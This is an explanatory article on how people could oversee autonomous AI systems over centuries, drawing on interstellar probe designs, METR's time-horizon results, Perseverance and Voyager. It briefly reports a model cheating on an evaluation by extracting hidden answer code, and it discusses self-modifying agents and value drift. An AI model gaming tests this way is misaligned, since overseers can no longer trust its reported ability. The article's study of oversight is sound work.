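# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Systems That Run for Centuries

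## What is the problem of overseeing a machine for centuries?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does, judge whether it is doing what it should, and step in when it is not. Today, overseers can usually ask the system's builders what a log entry means. But if a system runs for centuries, its builders die early in its working life, and the people responsible for it at the end grew up in a world the builders never saw. Whether those later people could still understand the machine depends partly on the machine and partly on archives, training and institutions.

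No AI system has run for anywhere near centuries. Such systems exist as designs, proposals and arguments, and the interstellar probe is the clearest case. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) starts from the fact that a signal takes years to reach a probe near another star, and the reply takes years to come back. Present spacecraft have some independence: a probe can enter a "safe" mode after a navigation failure, and a Mars rover will stop before an unexpected obstacle. But when something new happens, both wait for orders from Earth. A probe sent to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, could not wait, and would have to handle course corrections, maintenance, upgrades and faults on the way, and then a complicated arrival.

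Hein and Baxter sort such probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people wrote before launch. A Philosopher devises its own programme, with hypotheses and tests for things nobody foresaw. A Founder builds a habitat for later settlers, and an Ambassador handles first contact with extraterrestrials. Oversight depends heavily on the type. People on Earth can check an Explorer's conduct against its plan, but a Philosopher has no human-written plan, so they would have to judge whether it was doing sensible research.

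Some monitoring networks are meant to run for a century, including a 100-year system for the Beibu Gulf off southern China. Machines could also care for hazardous sites such as buried nuclear waste, where they would watch for leaks long after the company that buried it has gone. The most ambitious case is an institution run by AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. They say little about how likely this is.

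The running example here is a system with a 300-year mission. It could be a probe to Alpha Centauri, which would take roughly that long to arrive at about 1.5 per cent of the speed of light, or a network of instruments on a seabed. It acts on its own, learns, repairs itself and sends reports to an office on Earth. At 25 to 30 years a generation, the mission spans 10 to 12 generations. A 300-year mission that ended in 2026 would have begun in 1726, half a century before James Watt's first steam engines entered service. If each post in the office changes hands every 8 years, which is an assumption, there will be 37 handovers per post during the mission. Terms of 4 years would give 74 handovers, and terms of 15 years would give 19.

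### Stopping the system and knowing when to stop it

The people in that office are overseers. An overseer is a person or body with the duty and the authority to understand the system, judge its conduct and intervene. Stopping a probe is hard, because a stop command would arrive more than four years after somebody sent it. But even a perfectly reliable off switch would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the overseer would still have to know when to use it.

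Let F be the harm from stopping a healthy system and M the harm from leaving a faulty one running. An overseer who thinks the system is faulty with probability p does less expected harm by stopping it when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should stop the system whenever p is above 10 per cent.

Suppose that faults occur in 2 per cent of years, and that a certain pattern appears in the reports in 90 per cent of faulty years and 5 per cent of healthy ones. An overseer who sees the pattern and can read it should raise p, the probability of a fault, from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent and stop the system. An overseer who cannot read it stays at 2 per cent and leaves the system running every year, even with a working switch. The numbers are invented, but in general an overseer who can stop the system still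 needs to understand its reports to estimate p.

An overseer who cannot read the system's reports might decide to stop it whenever something looks strange. That is tolerable for some systems, such as a survey network that can lose a month of data. It is a much worse policy for a machine that keeps water out of a waste store, or for a probe that is braking, because stopping them may itself cause a disaster.

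Designers can build in limits that halt the system automatically when a danger they foresaw arises, but somebody still has to understand the system. In year 200, somebody will need that understanding to judge whether a limit set in year 0 still marks a danger or is being crossed only because the sea has warmed.

### How oversight fails

Over 300 years oversight can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

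Records may be lost because storage decays, an archive burns, or a budget cut ends the copying, or the system may never have logged the reason for a choice. Engineers know more about preventing these failures than about anything else on the list. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that digital error correction can keep errors out of stored information almost indefinitely, and that with copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. This is technically possible, but somebody still has to run the copying for 300 years, and copying can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

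Records can also survive after people have lost the ability to understand them. An overseer in year 190 might open a file from year 60 and find the entry "station 14 moved to class C after review". The overseer can read the words but can't tell what class C was, whether the move was routine or a response to a scandal, or whether a person or the system carried out the review. The overseers of year 60 knew all this and had no reason to write it down. They had interpretive knowledge, which is what a person must know, beyond what is in the records, to read the system's records and reports correctly.

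Some interpretive knowledge is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. An operator may be able to tell from a sensor's trace whether the sensor is failing or the water has really changed, yet be unable to explain how. An office has interpretive continuity when a later reader can still recover what the system did, why, and on whose authority, without relying on anyone's private memory. A handover is the transfer of an overseer's post together with its interpretive knowledge. If only the post passes on, the office loses some of its ability to interpret the system.

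People may also understand the system's records and still be unable to oversee it. They may lack the competence to tell a good decision from a bad one, perhaps because the system has done all such work for a century and nobody has practised it. Or they may lack authority. For example, an analyst in year 240 might see plainly that the system has gone wrong, but nobody has the right to send it a command because the treaty that gave her office its authority lapsed in year 150.

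Misread records are harder to catch than lost ones. People discover a lost record sooner or later, when they look for the file and can't find it. But an overseer who misunderstands "class C" may feel no doubt, because the archive is full and the staff and reports arrive as usual. Comprehension checks are meant to catch such misunderstandings. In these tests, overseers must predict or explain the system's behaviour before they see the answer, so a wrong prediction exposes a gap in their understanding.

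Both the overseers and the machine also change over time. Understanding drift is gradual change in what overseers believe about the system, which can make their beliefs less accurate. System drift is gradual change in the system itself through learning, repair or self-modification. The two can add up. For example, a manual that was completely accurate in year 20 may mislead everyone who relies on it in year 200.

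Value drift is the part of system drift that changes the goals the system pursues. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that exact copying does not rule it out, because an AI system with a long task has to keep learning. If its goals are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could shift them even while the original statement of the goals remains perfectly stored. They propose, among other things, restarting an original version and asking for its judgement. A reference copy is a stored, unaltered early version of this kind that people can restart and compare with the running one.

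Too little change can also be dangerous. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the future, such as an institution's goals, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. If a system ran for 300 years with no value drift, any mistake in its original instructions would persist the whole time unless someone kept both the understanding and the authority to correct it.

### How far present AI is from a 300-year mission

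No AI system available in late 2026 could run such a mission, though a widely quoted measure called the "time horizon" can make that seem closer than it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In 2025, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

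Growth has been fast since then. In May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, measured "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is best treated as a lower bound.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Evaluators who looked only at the score would have counted this as ability. The test had been designed only months earlier, and the people who wrote its tasks were available to inspect the runs.

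On 20 November METR released results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

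METR says that these time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model may spend far less than a week on a "one-week" task. Conversely, a thermostat can run unattended for thirty years even though its time horizon is negligible.

We can learn almost nothing about the mission by extrapolating the horizon. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 300 working years (about 600,000 hours) after just under 14 doublings, or around the start of 2031. But METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and nobody could split it into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a 300-year watch would consist of modest, repeated judgements like these, so we need to know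 how rarely the system gets one wrong. At one decision a day, the mission would involve about 109,500 decisions. A system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would still make about 11 mistakes, and the harm they did would depend on whether an overseer caught them. METR reports horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success, and explains that an accurate 99 per cent figure would need many more tasks, including very short ones.

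Performance also drops when the work is less tidy than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35 per cent of those of four to eight hours. Both figures had at least doubled since March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies a stricter standard of 80 per cent success to company data and gets task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI number is rough because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, but that adjustment can't explain the whole gap between 16 minutes and a working week. Part of the gap arises because METR times human testers who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may finish it much sooner. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real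 work?* (2026) tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

For a long mission, the results on judgement probably matter more than any of these lengths. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving here too, as Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year before. There are few tasks, so the pace of improvement is hard to estimate. But a system alone for decades would face many questions with no known answer to check against, and present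 models are weakest on these.

Hardware is another problem, because software is easy to copy but the chips, power supplies and sensors it depends on wear out. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that an AI system would need to sustain itself without people, including self-diagnosis, repair, spare parts, a lasting energy supply and semiconductor factories to make new hardware. He judges that AI lacks this capability now and that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century. The list is more useful than the estimate, which deserves little weight because language models supplied the difficulty ratings behind it. Hein and Baxter suggest that a probe could carry bulk material and a 3D printer and recycle worn components. Brackets and housings would be far easier to replace this way than processors.

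A machine's dependence on people helps them oversee it. Yamakawa notes that humanity might delay self-sufficient AI to keep its bargaining power. Unlike the probe, which nobody will visit, a seabed network needs a crew to bring spare parts every few years. The crew can withhold the parts, and it also has a regular reason to open the machine and learn how it works.

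## What must a distant system decide alone, and what can it tell its overseers?

Overseers can communicate with a distant probe only through signals that travel at the speed of light. Light takes about 8.3 minutes to cross one astronomical unit (au), the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. An exchange of one question and its answer takes about 11.5 days with a probe at 1,000 au, and about 8.7 years with one at Alpha Centauri, 4.37 light-years away. An overseer with a 30-year career could complete only three exchanges with a probe at Alpha Centauri.

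The delay grows during the flight. After 100 years at 1.5 per cent of the speed of light, the probe is 1.5 light-years away, and the answer to a question sent then arrives about three years later. From around year 263 the wait is longer than an 8-year posting, so whoever asks a question will have left before the answer arrives. If each question depends on the previous answer, there is time for only 12 questions in the last 91 years of the flight.

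When a decision can't wait for a message to reach the overseers and a reply to come back, they can set rules in advance and judge the results afterwards, but they can't approve the action. A seabed network with a cable to shore has almost no delay, so its overseers could approve one decision a day. If the network made a thousand decisions a day, they couldn't approve each one, and they would also have to rely more on rules set in advance.

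### How Mars operators stopped approving every step

Spacecraft operators have already made part of this change on Mars, where a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. In earlier rover missions, operators sent a fixed list of commands that set when the rover would wake, heat its motors, drive and switch off. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that planners had to leave generous margins because they couldn't predict how long each activity would take. On the Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28 per cent less time than allotted.

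Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has managed the schedule of a newer rover, Perseverance. Operators now send a set of activities with priorities, permitted time windows and limits such as a minimum battery charge. They can also make one activity depend on another, for example by allowing certain photographs only after a drive. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and gives each one a slot that satisfies every limit. It never moves an activity it has already placed. This rules out some better schedules but saves computing time on a processor far slower than a modern phone's. A second program then starts activities earlier or later as conditions change, and sends an activity back for rescheduling if it slips too far.

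*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days, revising its schedule about 16 times a day. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 per cent.

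Operators accepted this largely because of the testing that came first. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports 182 completed test cases and 59 problems that testers found before or alongside the rollout. Six more anomalies appeared during operations on Mars, but none forced the team back to the old method. The testers had real plans from about 500 Martian days and a nearly identical rover on Earth. The builders of a first probe to Alpha Centauri would have no earlier operations there to learn from.

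Even Perseverance gets new plans from people often. The figures from Reich and Chien, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), cover 257 plans over 429 Martian days, or about one new plan every 1.7 Martian days. We can therefore learn little from them about how the planner would perform after a decade without a new plan.

The rover has more freedom within each plan when it drives. A navigation system called AutoNav maps hazards and picks a path around them. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that Perseverance has used it for about 90 per cent of its distance, compared with about 5 per cent for the first generation of AutoNav on the Spirit and Opportunity rovers. Human drivers review its choices later. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how they do this, using an animation built from drive data of the paths the rover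 considered and the one it took.

The first drives planned by generative AI used a much more cautious arrangement. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later. Anthropic's Claude models studied orbital images and slope data, then proposed waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover starts following new instructions. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

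Claude did this work on Earth. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers made minor changes to the routes. The drivers divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor because ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed sand ripples more clearly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and two drives are a small sample. In any case, people approved the whole route before the rover moved. On Board Planner, the program that acts without approval, is a much simpler scheduler whose rules engineers can inspect.

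### What each type of probe decides alone

An interstellar probe would need much more freedom than Perseverance. The table lists what each of Hein and Baxter's four probe types would decide alone. The last column is an inference from those decisions.

| Probe | What it decides alone | What overseers would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Course corrections, repairs, responses to faults, and how to share time and communications among its sub-probes | Whether the destination matches the plan, and which tasks the probe has dropped |
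| Philosopher | What to study, which hypotheses to test, and perhaps how to change its own code | Why it chose those questions, what evidence it set aside, and how it has changed |
| Founder | What to build, which local materials to use, and how far to alter a planet | Which steps nobody can undo, and what the probe tested before taking them |
| Ambassador | How to respond to another intelligence within rules that people set before launch | What it has disclosed or promised, and how it interpreted those rules |

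An Explorer has the narrowest freedom, but its small decisions can still have large effects. Hein and Baxter imagine one that builds a larger telescope aperture to get sharper images. The new part shifts the probe's centre of mass, which makes the probe burn more fuel and shortens its working life. An overseer who received only the sharper images would think the change had gone well.

To compare probes, Hein and Baxter borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called "pragmatic general intelligence":

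Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and g is a goal. V is how far the agent can expect to achieve g in μ over a period T, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight ν(μ) is larger for environments the agent is more likely to meet, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. The sum runs over all environments, goals and periods. An agent scores highly if it can expect to achieve the goals that matter in the environments it is likely to meet.

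An Explorer's score can collapse even if nothing inside the probe has broken. In an invented example, an Explorer has one goal and is expected to achieve 0.9 of it in familiar surroundings and 0.05 in strange ones. If familiar surroundings carry 95 per cent of the weight, it scores about 0.86. If its destination turns out to be strange, and familiar surroundings carry only 20 per cent of the weight, the same machine scores 0.22.

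Hein and Baxter assume that an Explorer probe trained on the solar system earns a reward close to 0 in any environment sufficiently unlike it. Under this assumption, the probe's general intelligence falls towards 0 as the similarity between its destination and the solar system falls towards 0. A 3D printer gives the probe more possible actions but doesn't remove this limit, because the training still fixes which actions are available.

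This is a modelling claim, untested by any experiment in the paper, and the result follows almost directly from the assumption. A real system might keep some abilities in an unfamiliar place and lose others. The paper's Explorer also uses a pre-trained network and objectives that never change. Claude's Mars routes suggest that a broadly trained model can take on a specialised task when people supply the right background, but that was a mild test because engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.

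If the claim is even roughly right, it's bad for overseers. Reporting is one of the probe's goals, so the sum includes it. A probe that misunderstands its surroundings will probably describe them badly too, and its reports will get worse when overseers most need them. The same could happen to a seabed network that never moves, if the sea around it changes enough.

A Philosopher escapes the limit by learning, and Hein and Baxter suggest several ways it could do so. One is a Gödel machine, a theoretical program with two parts, one of which acts in the world while the other searches for a proof that some change to the program's code would increase its expected reward. When the machine finds a proof, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the utility function, which adds up its rewards and so defines success.

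In theory, such a machine does at least as well as an Explorer in every environment. But this guarantee covers reward as the machine measures it, which may not be what its overseers care about. Hein and Baxter leave open how anyone could be sure that a machine able to change its own utility function would avoid harmful actions. Its overseers would want a record of every change and the proof behind it, as well as the ordinary scientific results.

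Reviewing a decision afterwards may be too late with a Founder or an Ambassador. If an Ambassador answers a signal near Alpha Centauri, people on Earth learn about it 4.37 years later, and a correction takes another 4.37 years to arrive. Hein and Baxter expect such a probe to follow rules like a "Prime Directive" and to protect humanity's safety. People would have to write those rules before they knew what the probe would meet.

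The hardest decisions may also come all at once. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) proposes storing the main AI during the flight and running it at full capacity only near the target star, where solar panels could supply enough power. Overseers could spend almost three centuries watching simpler software do housekeeping. They would then have to judge an AI that none of them had seen at work, while waiting 8.7 years for each answer.

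### What fits into a report

Distance also limits how much data a probe can send. *Humanity's Journey to Interstellar Space* (McNutt, Paul and colleagues, 2021) describes a probe that could launch in the 2030s and leave the solar system at up to 7 au a year, about twice the speed of Voyager 1. At 1,000 au, it could send about 10 million bits a week to a very large array of radio dishes. This is 1.25 megabytes, less than many phone photos. But the probe would take more than 140 years to get that far, and its planned lifetime is 50 years.

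Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. With the same transmitter and receiver, a probe at Alpha Centauri could send about 130 bits a week, or 16 letters of plain text. A real interstellar probe would need a far stronger link, but its designers would still have to ration what it sent.

Suppose a probe at 1,000 au has instruments that record 1,000 bits a second, or about 605 million bits a week. The probe can send less than 2 per cent of that. People can set rules for choosing what to send, but when something unexpected happens the system has to judge what is worth reporting. A fault that distorts this judgement will also distort what overseers see.

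Perseverance's engineers already face a small version of this problem. Reich and Chien explain that the rover's planner works through many versions of a schedule each time it runs, and that sending them all would take up too much of the rover's link to Earth. The rover instead sends a summary containing the whole schedule and the starting and ending conditions. The engineers have the same scheduling code and know its inputs, so they can rerun it from the same starting conditions to recover every step.

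Overseers of a more complicated system could ask for four kinds of report, and would probably need a mixture.

Raw measurements take up the most space, but they are also the most useful to later generations, who can apply theories and methods that nobody had when the data arrived. Even raw data reflects the system's choices, because the system decided where to point the instruments.

Summaries are much shorter, but an overseer can't see what they leave out. To find omissions, overseers can request the raw data behind a random sample of summaries. If summaries omit something important in 5 per cent of hours, a check of 50 random hours has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one such hour. In the example above, sending the data for those 50 hours would fill the link for 18 weeks. The delay helps because the system sends its summaries before it learns which hours people will check. But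 it must keep the raw data until the request arrives, which takes at least 8.7 years for a system at Alpha Centauri.

A system can give overseers a reason for its action, such as "I moved the sensor because its readings had become unreliable." A stated reason is short and easy to read, but it may be wrong about what produced the decision, even if the sensor really was failing. A log made during the decision is better evidence. The animation of Perseverance's drive is evidence of this kind, because it uses data from the drive and shows the options the rover rejected. Such logs are longer than a stated reason, and people need training to read them.

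Overseers can score a system's predictions once the outcomes are known. The system might report an 80 per cent chance that a certain pump will fail within a year, and a year later overseers can check whether it did. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If a system makes 100 forecasts at 80 per cent and 80 come true, it scores 0.16. With the same outcomes, it would have scored about 0.20 if it had said 99 per cent every time, and 0.25 if it had said 50 per cent.

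Overseers should choose which questions the system must forecast, since it could get an excellent score by predicting only easy things. They also need to measure some outcomes independently, with a telescope or a research ship, or the system will supply both the forecasts and the results. A good score shows that the system understands its surroundings, but a system with bad goals could forecast just as well.

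Predictions also take few bits to send. If the questions come from a numbered list of 1,024, identifying one takes 10 bits and giving a probability to the nearest per cent takes 7, so even 130 bits a week would carry seven forecasts. But the shorter a message is, the more its reader must already know, and nobody on Earth could interpret these forecasts without the list.

### What a copy on Earth can show

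Overseers could avoid some of the waiting by running a copy of the system on Earth. They could ask the copy what it would do in an emergency and get an answer the same day. They could also test software updates on it before sending them to the probe, much as JPL tests commands on a virtual rover. If the probe reported a strange decision, they could put the copy in the same situation and see whether it made the same choice.

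Agreement between the probe and its copy would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they have the same training and the same original mistakes and so could be wrong in the same way. It suggests that the probe still behaves as its builders made it, but people need other evidence to tell whether the builders got it right.

The probe and its copy will also diverge over time. Suppose both start with an estimate of 4 dust impacts a day and move it a tenth of the way towards the observed rate each year. The probe enters a dustier region with 6 impacts a day, while the copy stays in a simulation with 4. After ten years the probe's estimate is about 5.3 and the copy's is still 4. If each raises an alarm at 25 per cent above its estimate, a day with 6 impacts sets off the copy's alarm but not the probe's. Both are working properly, but they have adapted to different impact rates. An overseer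 who saw only the disagreement might conclude that the probe had gone wrong.

Feeding the probe's data to the copy would reduce the gap between them. But data from Alpha Centauri would arrive 4.37 years late and include only what the probe chose to send. Even a small omission could matter a great deal if the probe had learned something important from the missing data.

Hein and Baxter suggest that a probe could transmit a copy of itself back to the solar system after exploring its target. It could also send home a "world model", a representation of what it had learned about the place, which people could use for simulations and experiments. Overseers would learn far more from either than from a written summary. But at 10 million bits a week, a one-terabyte AI model would take about 15,000 years to send, and even a ten-gigabyte one would take about 150 years.

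Until a probe has a much faster link, overseers could put the same test questions to it and to the copy, since the answers are short. The probe could also save snapshots of itself regularly and keep the data it learned from between snapshots. If its answers differed from the copy's, overseers could ask it to test the older snapshots on the same questions and report when the answers changed. They could then request the raw data from that period and look for what the probe had learned or what had gone wrong. Each of these requests would take another 8.7 years for a probe at Alpha Centauri.

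## What happened to understanding on missions that outlasted their builders?

The Voyager mission is the longest real trial of oversight after the builders have gone, though nobody planned it as one. NASA launched Voyager 2 on 20 August 1977 and Voyager 1 sixteen days later to study the outer planets, and both spacecraft were still working in 2026. Scientific American's *Proposed Interstellar Mission Reaches for the Stars, One Generation at a Time* gives their design life as 4.5 years, while McNutt and colleagues give it as 12. The longer figure would cover Voyager 2's flyby of Neptune in 1989. On either figure, the team has spent most of the mission running spacecraft that nobody had expected to last so long.

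### What Voyager's engineers left out of the record

Suzanne Dodd, who has managed the Voyager project since 2010, said in a 2020 article in the science magazine Eos that people had documented their decisions but not the thinking behind them. Many of the engineers who could have explained that thinking had died. According to Eos, documents preserve much of the original knowledge, but McNutt and colleagues describe documentation as "scarcely available" when problems arise.

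A decision is hard to revise when nobody recorded the reasons for it. Suppose operators have an old instruction to keep a heater on whenever a certain part is colder than 5°C, with no explanation. Decades later, power is short and the team would like to turn the heater off. They can't tell whether the limit protects an instrument that stopped working years ago or keeps fuel from freezing, in which case turning the heater off could end the mission.

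Voyager's team often filled such gaps by telephone. Dodd said they built up "a pretty good Rolodex" of retired colleagues, but by 2020 many of the people in it had died. She still recommends that long missions keep in close touch with their retirees. But an engineer who was 30 at launch and lived to 90 could answer questions only until year 60, and a 300-year mission would have another 240 years to run.

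Voyager has also benefited from people who stayed or came back. Dodd first joined in 1984, straight from college, and wrote command sequences for the Uranus and Neptune encounters (National Academies, *Keeping Voyager Alive*, 2026). Linda Spilker, who now leads the mission's science, took her first job after college on Voyager in 1977 (Al-Ahmed, *Voyager 1 at one light-day*, 2026). Her predecessor, Ed Stone, held the post for decades and died in 2024. Much of the original knowledge is gone, but after 49 years the team still includes people who remember the planetary flybys, so it has never had to rely on written records alone.

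### How the team repaired Voyager 1's memory

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal still reached Earth, and controllers could tell that the spacecraft was receiving their commands. The fault was in one of its three onboard computers, the flight data subsystem, which packages science and engineering data for transmission. Engineers had lost the data they would normally have used to find the fault.

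Voyager 1's engineers first needed to read the computer's memory. On 1 March 2024 they sent a command they called a "poke", which made the computer's software try different sequences in case one worked around the damage. *We finally know why NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft stopped communicating* explains that they hoped this would prompt a full readout of the memory. A signal took about 22.5 hours to travel each way, and the reply arrived on 3 March. In a March update, NASA (2024) described a burst of activity from one section of the computer that differed from the rest of the unreadable data stream.

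The engineers had some difficulty decoding the readout before they realised it was the one they wanted. SlashGear's *How NASA Fixed Voyager 1 From 15 Billion Miles Away* reports that they compared it with an earlier readout and found about 3 per cent of the memory corrupted. They traced the corruption to a single failed chip that had held some of the computer's software.

The engineers couldn't repair the chip, so they decided to move the lost code elsewhere in the memory. No single space was big enough for all of it, so they split the code into sections, stored them in different places and adjusted them so they would still work together. They also had to update references to the old location in other parts of the software.

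They began with the code that packages engineering data, because it would let them check the spacecraft's health. They sent it on 18 April, and on 20 April they received usable engineering data for the first time in five months (NASA, 2024). They then moved the remaining code, and Live Science's *NASA reports computer 'anomaly' on Voyager 1 following historic light-day milestone* dates the full fix to June.

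NASA's account doesn't separate what the team learned from documents, from people and from its own tests, but the steps suggest a rough division. Without the stored record of the earlier readout, the engineers would have struggled to tell damaged memory from healthy memory. To move the code, they also had to know what each section did and which other sections used it. Old documents, retired colleagues and close study of the code could each have supplied part of this. The team had to work out for itself where the damage was and how to rearrange the code, and it could confirm the new arrangement only by sending it and waiting.

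This repair needed at least three exchanges with the spacecraft, one to get the readout, one to restore the engineering data and one or more to restore the science data. The signals for three exchanges with Voyager 1 traveled for less than six days in total. For a probe at Alpha Centauri they would travel for about 26 years, so the people who finished the repair might never have met those who began it. They would need to know why their predecessors had chosen each step, the kind of information Dodd found missing from Voyager's records.

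The repair also depended on Voyager's software being unable to learn. People write every intended change to it, so engineers could treat an unexplained difference between two readouts as a likely fault. If a learning system had rewritten 40 per cent of its memory since the last readout and a failed chip had corrupted another 3 per cent, only about 7 per cent of the differences would be damage. To pick out the fault, engineers would have to understand what the system had learned, and Voyager's history doesn't show whether they could.

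### Voyager 1 in late 2026

On 14 November 2026, three years to the day after the first fault, the team found that Voyager 1 had again stopped sending science and engineering data. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) announced the problem four days later, on the day the spacecraft reached one light-day from Earth. At that distance, engineers wait two days for a reply to a signal they send.

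Voyager 1's carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries its data, is still arriving, which shows that the transmitter works and that another computer is keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that NASA suspects a fault in the computer that gathers and formats the data. Engineers are also checking whether the problem is linked to a 48-hour loss of contact in October, and finding the cause could take weeks or longer. Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, relaying a CNN report, says a NASA spokesperson confirmed later in November that the fault remained unresolved.

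The team is approaching the new fault as it did the old one, according to Live Science. It can draw on a repair it made only two years ago. A fault that recurred after 60 years would be a harder test, because the later team would have only the earlier team's written records.

Equipment can also become important again after decades of disuse. In 2024, Voyager 1 automatically turned off one of its two radio transmitters as its power ran low. *Keeping the Legendary Voyager Spacecraft Alive* (Howell and Jun, 2026) recounts that engineers regained contact a few days later through the other transmitter, which nobody had used since 1981. On a longer mission, the last person to use such a part could have died a century before it was needed again.

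Power is now the main limit on the mission. Each Voyager gets its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium and loses about four watts a year. In April 2026 the team turned off a particle instrument on Voyager 1, leaving two of its ten science instruments in use. Clarksville Online's *NASA Powers Down Voyager 1 Instrument to Extend Life of Interstellar Spacecraft* (2026) reports that the science and engineering teams had agreed years earlier on the order in which they would turn things off. Such a list lets a later team use the judgement of people who may have left. But if conditions change, the team also needs to know the reasons for the order.

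The engineers could also test a change on one spacecraft before trying it on the other. In one procedure, nicknamed the "Big Bang", they replaced a group of powered devices with alternatives that use less electricity. Howell and Jun report that the engineers tried it first on Voyager 2, which had more power to spare and was closer to Earth. It worked, and they completed the same change on Voyager 1 in September. Such a test would be less useful for two probes that had learned separately for decades, because a change that was safe for one might harm the other.

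### Regaining control of an abandoned spacecraft

Voyager has had a team throughout its life, but the International Sun-Earth Explorer-3 (ISEE-3), which NASA launched in 1978, lost its team when the agency shut it down in 1997. In 2014, a group of independent scientists, engineers and programmers agreed with NASA to try to put the spacecraft back to work. Howell and Jun report that the group briefly fired its thrusters. The attempt failed, probably because the spacecraft lacked nitrogen.

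The group commanded the spacecraft 17 years after its operators left it, and worn-out hardware seems to have stopped them before any lack of knowledge did. This is mildly encouraging for a system whose office closes and later reopens. But only 36 years had passed since launch, so people who had built or flown the spacecraft could still have been alive to help. Firing a thruster also takes much less understanding than judging whether an autonomous system has made a sensible decision.

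### A succession plan for a 50-year mission

McNutt and colleagues want to prepare before launch for the loss of Interstellar Probe's builders. Most designers of the proposed 1,000 au mission would retire or die during its planned 50-year life. Janet Vertesi, a Princeton University sociologist who spent two years observing the team behind NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, advised them on how to hand the mission on to their successors.

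Vertesi mainly recommends that key posts change hands every 7 to 10 years, on dates known in advance. On most NASA missions, a principal investigator, the scientist who leads an instrument or a whole mission, can stay for decades. The team comes to depend on that person, and a sudden death or retirement takes away knowledge that nobody had prepared to pass on. With fixed terms, leaders know from the start that someone else will take over.

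Successors would learn as apprentices beside the people they will replace. Kathleen Mandt, a member of the study team who once served in the US Navy, told Eos that the Navy expects leaders to train their successors, but that she rarely sees this in space science. An apprentice can learn things a manual would miss, such as how an instrument behaves just before it gives a bad reading.

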